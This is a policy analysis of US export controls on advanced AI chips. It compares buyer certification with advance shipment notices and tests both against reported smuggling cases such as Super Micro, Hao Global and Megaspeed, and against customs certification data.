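### Burdens, lies, unread reports and leaks

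Lawful companies would do most of the paperwork. Some had already complained to BIS that its 2022 controls were so complicated that smaller firms would break them by accident or turn away lawful customers to be safe. One commenter said the controls affected tens of millions of products, software and technologies. BIS denied that the rules were too complex for most people to understand, but it simplified them.

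Supporters can answer that a disclosure duty for AI chips would cover far fewer products, and that a seller already knows most of what it would have to report. Letting one notice cover several shipments would reduce the work further. Some disclosure also helps other companies. Since November 2023, exporters have had to put the classification of advanced chips on the commercial invoice. BIS added this requirement partly because foreign companies had asked for broader labelling. A distributor in Singapore that receives a server can now see from the invoice that the product is controlled.

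The more serious objection is that smugglers lie. A smuggler who sets up a plausible new company can fool an honest seller, whose notice will look like any other. Or a smuggler with a helper at a distributor can describe the servers as ordinary computers and file no notice.

A universal duty to disclose makes lying harder. The smuggler needs an address that exists, a company whose owners don't attract attention and a building that could plausibly hold the servers. If the server maker, the distributor and the buyer all have to report, their reports have to match. Customs officers can also stop a controlled shipment that has no confirmation number, and exporters use a Cargo Systems Messaging Service code to mark shipments that needed a notice. But all this only works if somebody checks the reports, including by visiting the addresses.

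Under the 2023 design, the tracking system would confirm on the 25th day that a supplier could ship if no agency had objected. A notice that nobody read would presumably go through, unlike an unread licence application. An overworked agency therefore disrupts trade less with notices than with licences, but it also stops fewer bad shipments. Supporters could reply that software can compare names and addresses with blacklists, and add up orders across sellers, before an official opens a file. This would catch careless smugglers and show officials which notices to read first.

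Companies also worry about confidentiality, because a notice shows a supplier's customers, prices and volumes, all of which are valuable to competitors. BIS says that a statute requires it to withhold certain business information unless officials find that releasing it is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for congressional committees. That requirement doesn't protect the information from hackers. A database with the location of every large group of AI chips would also be useful to chip thieves, so an authority that collected it would create a new security risk while trying to reduce diversion. It could reduce that risk by storing locations separately from owners' names or by deleting old records.

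The secrecy rules that reassure Nvidia's customers could also make it harder for BIS to give Malaysia's trade minister the list of buyers he asked for, even though his officials are much better placed than BIS's to visit a site in Johor.

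## The case for combining the two, and the case that neither is enough

A government could combine certification and disclosure by requiring disclosure by default and exempting certified companies from some of it, so that officials have more time for the remaining notices.

As relief, a certified company might file nothing, file one notice a year, or file as usual but ship without a waiting period. Any of these would give a company a reason to accept audits, but whether officials would catch more diversions is more important.

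### How an exemption could help officials

The numbers in this example are invented. An authority receives 10,000 notices a year, and 100 of them hide a diversion. Screening software flags 80 of those 100, along with 5% (495) of the 9,900 honest notices. Officials have enough staff to investigate only 200 of the 575 flagged notices. They pick these at random, and an investigation always uncovers the truth. About 14% of the flagged notices (80 of 575) hide a diversion, so officials catch about 28.

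Now the authority exempts certified companies, which send 5,000 of the shipments but account for only 10 of the diversions. The other 5,000 shipments include 90 diversions. The software flags 72 of these, along with about 246 honest notices. Nearly 23% of the roughly 318 flagged notices involve diversions, so the same 200 investigations catch about 45.

If the certified shipments include 50 diversions instead of 10, the remaining notices and the diversions among them both fall by half, so a flagged notice is no more likely to be a diversion than it was before.

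| Diversions among the 5,000 certified shipments | Notices flagged | Diversions caught by 200 investigations |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption, everyone screened | 575 | 28 |
| 10 | 318 | 45 |
| 30 | 303 | 37 |
| 50 | 288 | 28 |
| 70 | 273 | 18 |

More generally, let N be the number of notices that officials screen and D the number of diversions among them. If the software flags a share s of the diversions and a share f of the honest notices, the chance that a flagged notice is a diversion is sD ÷ (sD + f(N − D)). For a given s and f, this chance rises only when D/N rises. Exempting certified shipments therefore helps only if diversion is rarer among them than among all shipments, which in this example means rarer than 1 in 100.

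The exemption also helps only when officials are short of staff. If they could investigate all 575 flagged notices, they would catch 80 diversions without the exemption and at most 72 with it. In this example, the exemption starts to reduce the number of diversions caught once officials can carry out about 518 investigations.

Someone also has to audit the certified companies. If the same officials do this, the gain disappears once the audits take as much time as about 77 of the 200 investigations.

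The biggest weakness in the argument is that smugglers can react. Once they learn that nobody looks at certified shipments, they have a reason to buy from a certified company, bribe one of its employees or get certified themselves. The gain would disappear if only 40 of the 90 diversions outside the certified group moved into it.

Officials might not notice. Suppose they spent a whole year's 200 investigations on randomly chosen certified shipments. They would find two diversions on average if the group contained 50, and fewer than one if it contained 10. They would quite likely find none if the group contained 10, and could find none even if it contained 50. They would probably learn more by counting the servers at certified sites, because one visit can cover many shipments.

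An authority could get the same gain by having certified companies keep filing notices and reviewing those notices last. Officials would then still have the records when they needed to trace a server or add up one buyer's orders. Better software would help about as much. If it flagged only 2.5% of honest notices instead of 5%, officials would catch about 49 diversions without any exemption.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

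BIS came closest to a combined system in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 15 January 2025. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and then relaxed that requirement according to the buyer's country, the size of the order and whether BIS had certified the buyer. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, shows four main ways to get chips:

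- **Close partners.** Companies based in the United States or in 18 other places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, needed no licence for chips they received there. They signed a one-time promise about what they would do with the chips. The seller had to send this to BIS before the first shipment if the buyer was getting 253 million TPP, or roughly 16,000 H100s.
- **Small orders.** A buyer almost anywhere outside the D:5 countries and Macau could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Companies with headquarters in those places were excluded. The seller had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.
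- **Licences within a national quota.** BIS would generally approve licences for other countries until each had received 790 million TPP over 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. It would then refuse them. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double the quota.
- **Certified data centres.** Universal validated end users could build in many countries under one authorisation, within limits on where they put their chips. National validated end users needed a separate authorisation for each country.

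The Malaysian operator's order of 4,000 chips, or 64 million TPP, was too big for the small-order route unless spread over three calendar years. Otherwise, the operator could have sought a licence, which would have used about 8% of Malaysia's quota, or applied for national validated end-user status.

The universal status shows how certification can replace one kind of notice with another. A holder had to give BIS the address of any new site 180 days before chips went there, and could then receive shipments without a licence for each. BIS would have known about the site in advance without reviewing every shipment.

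BIS also planned to ask for more information in the 25-day notices for less powerful chips. Sellers would have had to say whether the chips were going into a cluster, how powerful the finished cluster would be and whether outsiders would rent it. The answers would have given officials some information about possible misuse as well as diversion.

The small-order route had an obvious loophole. BIS applied the annual limit to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company couldn't multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries. But ten companies with no visible connection could each have ordered 1,700 chips, and if their suppliers sent 150 at a time, nobody would have had to notify BIS before shipping. The suppliers would still have had to send BIS copies of the buyers' promises within 30 days of shipment. If all ten companies shared an address, an official who compared the copies might have noticed.

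No one knows how well this would have worked, because BIS never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and American partners and allies. A Malaysian company had good reason to object, since the quota depended on its country rather than its conduct.

When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, it left a gap in the controls on chip sales to Chinese companies' branches outside China. The rule seems to have replaced an older licence requirement for selling the strongest chips to these branches with a worldwide one, so once BIS stopped enforcing it, no requirement clearly covered the sales. About a year later, the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for these branches. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that it is unclear how many chips the branches bought in the meantime.

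BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 but kept a few parts, according to A&O Shearman. One is a licence exception for chips going to private companies for manufacturing or storage. Sellers that use it must be able to account for the number of chips entering and leaving each facility, and must update their records at least every six months.

### The five-country rule of November 2026

In place of a worldwide system, BIS now requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw an unusually high risk of diversion. Sellers to American-owned buyers in those countries file monthly reports instead of obtaining licences.

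This gives one group of buyers relief and still makes sellers disclose something, as the combined approach would, but buyers qualify by being American rather than by passing an audit. If an American company bought the Malaysian operator, the supplier would no longer need a licence for the 500 servers, even if the building, staff and tenants stayed the same. It would still need one if it knew that Chinese companies would rent more than the remote-access limit.

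The screening argument can still justify the waiver if American-owned buyers in these countries divert chips less often than other buyers there. They may well, since a parent company in Texas has more to fear from American prosecutors than a company with no American owners. Checking where a company is based is also much cheaper for officials than auditing its data centre. But smugglers can set up companies in the United States too.

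The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wants the five governments, and others, to help prevent evasion. It warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Malaysia therefore has a reason to find out who imports its chips, whether or not any operator volunteers for an audit.

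### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress is considering a bill that would combine audits and advance notice in a different way. Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House on 18 December 2025. As introduced, it would require a separate Commerce Department licence for each sale of advanced data-centre chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The department would have to send each application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it, and Congress could use that time to pass a resolution blocking the sale.

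The department would have to tell the committees how many chips a sale involved and who would use them. It would also have to certify, among other things, that it had "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to stop the buyer from helping the country's military or intelligence services. It would have to include its analysis, so members of Congress could judge the reasons for a sale as well as the facts.

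For other countries, the bill would let "trusted United States persons" send chips abroad without a licence. These would mostly be companies that run their own data centres, since a trusted company would have to keep owning and controlling the chips once they were in use. To qualify, a company would have to:

- meet security standards that cover its buildings, networks, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips;
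- keep at least half of its total computing power in the United States;
- have no more than 10% of its ultimate ownership in the hands of entities based in the countries of concern.

The Commerce Department would write the detailed standards, including a preference for companies that buy chips from factories supporting American manufacturing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, the aim is to let American companies sell AI services to allies while keeping physical control of the most powerful processors.

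The bill's exemption is closer to real certification than the five-country waiver, because the company has to meet security standards as well as be American. However, the bill calls for "annual audit or attestation requirements", so the exemption would rest on self-certification if the department accepted a signed attestation. The quality of the programme would depend on regulations that nobody has written yet.

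The two halves of the bill also apply to different sales. The Commerce Department gives Congress advance notice only of sales to the countries of concern, while the exemption for trusted companies applies only to sales elsewhere. Trusted companies would therefore gain no relief from the notice, and the bill would do little to help officials sort a large number of notices from the private sector.

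The bill is close to becoming law. In early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for more than half a century.

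The people told Eastland that the bill had changed little. She described provisions on remote access and a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to countries of concern. She didn't mention the exemption for trusted companies, so it is unclear whether that survived.

### Should officials approve every sale?

Some lawmakers want officials to judge every sensitive sale separately. The Overwatch Act would bar the Commerce Department from using a general licence for sales to the countries of concern. BIS also chose case-by-case licensing when it loosened its rules in January 2026 on exporting certain less powerful chips to China.

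A licence can carry conditions that fit the sale. For the Chinese sales, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample it chooses from each batch. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the quantity the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must also secure the chips and check who uses them remotely, according to a summary on JD Supra. An authority that only receives notices couldn't easily impose conditions like these.

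Licensing also looks better in the invented example than its critics allow. Officials there investigate 200 of 575 flagged notices and catch 28 diversions, but the other 52 flagged diversions go ahead because nobody investigates them. If officials had to approve each sale, they could approve the unflagged orders at once and hold the 375 flagged orders they had no time to investigate. That would stop all 80 flagged diversions, compared with 45 under the exemption for certified companies.

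The delay would harm the 323 honest buyers whose orders were stuck in the same queue. Their orders are only about 3% of honest orders, but a data centre that waits six months for its servers may lose its customers. The queue would also grow each year unless officials got more staff or refused unexamined orders. Politicians and companies would press them to release the orders still in the queue.

A notice system could get the same result by letting officials pause the waiting period for any notice they flag, and a government could limit this to risky buyers.

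Licensing does less about what happens after approval. Officials who approve 500 servers for a building in Johor still need a way to check whether the servers are there a year later.

### Chips that report their location

Supporters of the Chip Security Act want chips or their holders to keep showing where the chips are after delivery. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. It would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reports that the act is going into the defence bill along with the Overwatch Act.

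The most ambitious method is to have the chip answer an electronic message, or "ping". These designs usually time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's answer reaches a computer in Singapore within five milliseconds of the ping, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could answer in time. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds, however good its connection. The chip would sign its answer with a secret key so that another machine in Johor couldn't answer for it.

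Remote location checks would cover the period after the first delivery, which notices miss, and a smuggler couldn't defeat them with false paperwork. A chip without an internet connection couldn't respond, but the missing response would give inspectors a reason to visit. The checks would do little about misuse of rented chips, because renting a chip doesn't move it.

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose facility inspections or company attestations instead of pings, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), a blogger who says they have no legal experience, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's version calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. An operator that knew the date could fill its racks with borrowed servers or hide what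 it didn't want inspectors to see. The department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. If it chose attestations, the law would add very little to the promises buyers already make.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

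Nvidia's own actions have since weakened the claim of infeasibility. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for American government audits. This requirement doesn't show that the software would withstand an owner who tried to fool it. It also covers companies that deal openly with Nvidia, while a smuggler is more likely to buy through a distributor.

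### Companies that want fewer controls

Many companies think Washington already controls too much, and their simplest complaint is about cost. Holland & Knight says the November 2026 rule creates a significant new compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, foundries, data centres and cloud providers. Under a combined system, a company might have to pay for audits and still file notices, and a small operator might find that earning the relief costs more than the relief is worth.

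Chip companies also argue that tighter limits can hurt the United States. Nvidia led a successful campaign in 2025 against the Gain AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on AI chips over buyers in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the bill "detrimental" to the country, though he told senators in December 2026 that he didn't recall saying so. Nvidia had money at stake. Even with its best chips barred, it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced ones to the China region in the three months to October 2026.

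The argument can still be right. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have more reason to buy Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers get more money to improve them. Controls might then slow China for a few years and leave it with a stronger chip industry of its own. The Overwatch Act seems to allow for this possibility, since the bill would have the director of national intelligence assess whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips.

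This argument is mainly about which chips to sell to China, and it does little to show that officials shouldn't know where restricted chips end up. If Washington allowed more sales, there would be fewer restricted chips to smuggle, but someone would still have to track the rest. A company could oppose the limits and still support a notice that takes little work to file, while a company that supports the limits could reasonably object to giving its customer list to a government that may leak it.

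## Known cases of chip diversion, tested against both approaches

Nobody has counted the AI chips that smugglers have taken to China. The published estimates extrapolate from a few known cases, and most of the volume in those cases is alleged and has not been tested in court.

### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would be smuggled into China in 2023 (CNAS, 2023). Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. It also argued that smuggling on this scale should be expected because China has a long history of it, the United States has rarely punished it, and American chips are better than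 those China can buy legally.

The most recent estimate, in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

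Epoch AI estimated chip diversion from both ends of the trade. On the supply side, it listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted this figure because accusations can be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The result depends heavily on the share of diversions that investigators find. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the true total is 520,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. Epoch AI allowed for all these rates and used 25% as its middle value, partly because authorities detect about that share of tax evasion. Its median supply-side estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

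On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the chips each might sell. Reselling these chips is legal in China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that users bring in without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

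The two results are fairly close, but they are not independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both and the dealer figures follow CNAS's earlier model. Averaging the two sets of simulations also made the final range narrower than either original range. The order of magnitude, hundreds of thousands of chips, is more reliable than the specific figure of 660,000.

Two cases, a group of servers from Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up nearly 90% of the alleged volume, so any judgement about which approach would have stopped more smuggling depends heavily on them.

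In the cases below, certification means the data-centre programme of 2024, in which officials vetted buyers, could visit them and received an inventory every six months. Advance disclosure means that sellers had to name the buyer, end user, address and quantity, then wait 25 days, as they do for some less powerful chips. Neither system covered these sales, so each answer is a judgement about what would probably have happened.

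### The Super Micro servers

In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker used a company in South-east Asia as a front for Chinese buyers. The company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user. The servers often went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which allegedly had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

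The broker has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and his trial would move to March 2027, Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. The manager was still a fugitive in October 2026. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the three deceived it. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an internal investigation, the company dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules.

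Super Micro's compliance staff had vetted Company-1 but became suspicious, and as the orders grew they put shipments on hold and started audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the two insiders got the holds lifted, arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers. Security cameras filmed the broker and another man using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas before a Commerce Department inspection that December.

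An audit that matched serial numbers to a list could therefore have passed a warehouse full of empty boxes. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. An H100 can draw 700 watts, so at that rate the chips alone would need 56 megawatts. An inspector who asked to see the site's power supply, or picked twenty servers and had them switched on, would probably have found the fraud in an afternoon.

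But Company-1 would have had to apply for certification first, and it had no reason to. If it was in Thailand, as Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports, its supplier needed no licence to ship there at the time. Certification would have helped only if buyers could not get large orders without it.

Advance notices would have named Company-1 as the end user, which was false but plausible. Officials would probably have let the first few orders through, but the total ordered would have been harder to explain. Super Micro's compliance staff worked out from similar information that something was wrong, but the people who profited from the sales could allegedly overrule them. Those insiders could not have lifted a BIS hold. Of the four cases, this one provides the strongest evidence for notices with a waiting period, though the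 notices would have worked only if officials had added up the orders and investigated the false leases.

### Hao Global

The second case is much smaller, but the buyer, a company near Houston called Hao Global, and its owner have pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. About $50 million worth reached China.

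The company had been inactive for ten years when it started buying chips, and it operated from a vacant office suite. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney, who called it a shell company with almost no assets and said it received more than $50 million in wire transfers from people and companies with ties to China. The owner had acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence. He then sent the first shipment to Singapore with papers describing it as "Computer Servers", and it went on to Hong Kong. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped another shipment, of 32 chips, in Atlanta.

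A certification programme for foreign data centres would not have covered a sale between two American companies. An export notice would not have helped either, because Hao Global was the exporter and lied about what the chips were. The supplier's only recorded protection was the buyer's written promise, so the case shows that self-certification does little to stop a buyer who intends to lie.

A duty to report large sales inside the United States would probably have worked. The supplier seems to have had no part in the fraud, and a report that a dormant company wanted $160 million of AI chips would have been easy to check by visiting the address. Such a duty would also cover many honest American buyers, including universities and start-ups.

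The Hao Global case also counts against BIS's decision to exempt American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries from its new licence requirement. American ownership did not stop Hao Global from diverting chips, and a similar company might qualify for the exemption by setting up a Malaysian branch.

Prosecutors in a related case accuse a man of hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", in a New Jersey warehouse. An undercover agent watched them do it in May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. With the labels replaced, neither a customs form nor a quick look at a box would have identified the chips.

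### Megaspeed

Megaspeed differs from the first two cases because nobody has charged it with anything and it runs a real cloud business. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that, according to company filings, Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, changed its name in March 2023, and grew its assets from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. On its website, Megaspeed describes itself as an Nvidia cloud partner. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called it a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese government-owned cloud company. Megaspeed's current registered owner is a Singapore company, Swiftdata.

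American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed in 2024 while monitoring the chip trade, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in server purchases. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* describes this inquiry and a June 2025 visit to Megaspeed by American officials, who also interviewed its chief executive. Singapore's prime minister has since said that police found no basis for prosecuting her, although the inquiry into the company continues (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*).

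When BIS blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. The listing also covered Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called this a mistake and denied diverting restricted chips, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

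The main public evidence is a gap between two counts of Megaspeed's chips. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in transit, in storage or sold lawfully. If Nvidia took its inventory well before November 2025, some had not yet arrived. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

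Malaysia, where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rents data-centre space, hasn't settled the question either. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the trade ministry says it never gave the subsidiary an export permit. Malaysia has required permits only since July 2025, so the lack of one does not rule out earlier, lawful exports. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed denies diverting chips and hired an American law firm in November 2026 to count its chips and assess its compliance.

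Certification looks better here than in the other cases. If Megaspeed had been certified, BIS could have compared its six-monthly inventories with its suppliers' shipping records. A gap of 50,000 chips would have stood out long before journalists found it, and Megaspeed would have had to explain it. Megaspeed had real data centres and a partnership with Nvidia, so it might also have been willing to apply. It might well have passed, though, since much of what inspectors would have seen was genuine.

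The June 2025 visit shows the limits of a single inspection. Seventeen months later, BIS still described only a risk. Officials who visit a company in Singapore can't count its servers in Malaysia, and the location of the 50,000 chips is unknown.

Advance notices would have given American officials little new information, because they already suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. But they lacked a simple way to stop deliveries while they investigated. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but it did so voluntarily. With a 25-day wait on every shipment, officials could have held Megaspeed's orders from 2024 on. This would have stopped any smuggling, but it would have badly damaged Megaspeed's business if the company was operating lawfully, and nobody has yet proved that it was smuggling.

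### The 917 servers in Singapore

Singapore's prosecutors have charged five people and six companies over servers that Aperia International, a local firm, resold. According to Tom's Hardware, Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 purchases between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that both buyers had reason to believe the servers were linked to criminal conduct by Aperia. The prosecutors also charged Aperia and three other firms in July 2026, alleging false statements. None of the defendants has stood trial.

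Epoch AI counts about 10,000 diverted chips in this case. If each of the 917 servers held eight chips, they would hold 7,336 in total, so Epoch AI's count and the server count may not cover the same goods. Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but its courts can convict people of lying in Singapore without deciding whether the servers reached China.

An American server maker's notice would have named Aperia as the buyer, but no notice would have covered the 41 later sales, because the existing duty ends with the first delivery. A duty that also covered resales would have shown officials that two little-known companies were buying an average of 22 servers at a time. No single purchase was remarkable, so the notices would have helped only if someone had read them together.

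The notices would also have needed to state where the servers would run. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue in 2025 but used only about 1% of its chips, because most chips sold to companies there go straight to other countries. Notices that gave only the buyer's address would have made thousands of ordinary sales look like Aperia's.

An audit of Aperia might have found the fraud if inspectors had asked for its sales records and then visited its customers. But the 2024 programme covered data centres, and a trader that sells every server within weeks has none left for inspectors to count.

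### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Certification audit | Advance notice | Evidence for these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Probably, if inspectors tested machines and power; but the buyer had no reason to apply | Probably, after the first few orders | Fairly strong: one guilty plea, detailed charges, compliance staff who noticed |
| Hao Global | No | Not for exports; probably, if the duty covered sales inside the United States | Strong: guilty pleas |
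| Megaspeed | Would have shown the gap in numbers, though not its cause | Would have allowed officials to hold deliveries | Weak: no charges, disputed facts |
| 917 servers in Singapore | Doubtful, since the seller was a trader | Only if the duty covered resales | Weak: untested charges and little detail about vetting |

Notices do slightly better in this table, mainly because they do not depend on the smuggler's cooperation, but most of that advantage comes from generous assumptions. In every case the notice works only if someone reads it and the duty to file is broader than the existing American one. Depending on the case, the duty would have to cover sales of the most powerful chips outside China, sales inside the United States, or resales.

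The audits in these cases did badly, but sellers conducted most of them. A seller has a reason not to look too closely at its best customers, and at Super Micro, salespeople allegedly interfered directly. Government inspections would remove that conflict of interest but could still fail if announced in advance. Gregory Allen, a technology policy analyst, told a House committee about a press investigation in December 2024 that found smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied serial numbers from servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Surprise inspections would make this much harder.

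Order size alone also triggered some checks. Epoch AI quotes a press account of a broker, "William", whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was big enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI still counts the chips as smuggled, so either the inspection failed or someone got around it.

The licence requirement of November 2026 would now cover Megaspeed, Aperia and, if it was Thai, Company-1. It would not cover Hao Global's purchases, which took place inside the United States.

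### What detected cases leave out

There are other known cases besides these four. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has also indicted nine people over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, about three-quarters of smuggling has never come to light.

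The undetected cases probably differ from the detected ones. A scheme that moves half a billion dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks is easier to notice than one that moves twenty servers a month to a buyer with a working data centre. Every diversion case that Epoch AI found went through middlemen, who talk to customers, journalists and sometimes undercover agents. A Chinese company that set up its own foreign subsidiary and kept quiet might never appear in such a list, and it could also pass an audit.

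Cases chosen because they went wrong also can't be used to estimate false alarms. Megaspeed's growth from $33 million to $3 billion in assets looks suspicious in hindsight, but honest cloud companies also grew very fast in 2024. If officials had stopped every new buyer with a sudden large order, they would have caught Hao Global and perhaps Company-1, but nobody knows how many lawful businesses they would have held up for each one caught.

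The cases also can't show whether certified companies behave better, because none of these buyers is known to have held a data-centre certificate from BIS. Smugglers would also have adapted to either system. If notices had been compulsory in 2024, the people behind Company-1 might have split its orders among ten firms, and Super Micro's compliance staff might never have become suspicious.

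## Do certified companies break the rules less often? Evidence from customs

The known diversion cases can't show whether certified companies break the rules less often than others, but customs officials have been certifying companies for more than twenty years. In November 2001 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which offers companies fewer cargo inspections if they meet its security standards. It has almost 11,000 members, who accounted for just over half of American imports by value in fiscal 2023.

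According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit that Congress required, CBP linked CTPAT members to only about 1% of the smuggling and other security incidents it recorded in fiscal 2020 to 2024. That share is much too low, and even an accurate one would not show whether CTPAT makes companies careful or merely attracts careful ones.

### How CTPAT works

A company that wants to join tells CBP how it controls access to its buildings, seals its containers and screens its staff and business partners. CBP compares this description with its minimum criteria for that type of company and checks the applicant's customs record. If CBP is satisfied, it certifies the company in the first of three tiers. A CBP specialist should then visit within a year, if practicable. A company that meets the criteria moves up to the second tier ("validated"), and one that goes well beyond them can reach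 the third. The law requires another visit at least every four years.

The main benefit of membership is a lower risk score. CBP's computers score every arriving shipment, and officers use the scores to choose which cargo to examine. A first-tier importer's score can fall by up to 20% of the threshold for high-risk cargo, according to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008), and higher tiers can get larger reductions. Members may also use faster lanes at land borders. Under agreements covering 45 countries, CBP and other customs authorities recognise each other's certified companies, so a mistaken certificate in one country can reduce scrutiny in another.

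CTPAT resembles the data-centre programme that BIS created in 2024, but CTPAT gives its first benefits on paper evidence alone. BIS's committee could ask to visit a data centre before approving it.

### What the 2026 audit found

GAO counted about 215,000 incidents over the five years and found that CBP had linked 480 members, about 4% of the total membership, to roughly 2,200 of them. An incident might be marijuana in a lorry, counterfeit goods in a shipping container or people hidden on a train. Almost half of the members' incidents involved drugs. Of the 480 members, 160 had more than one incident.

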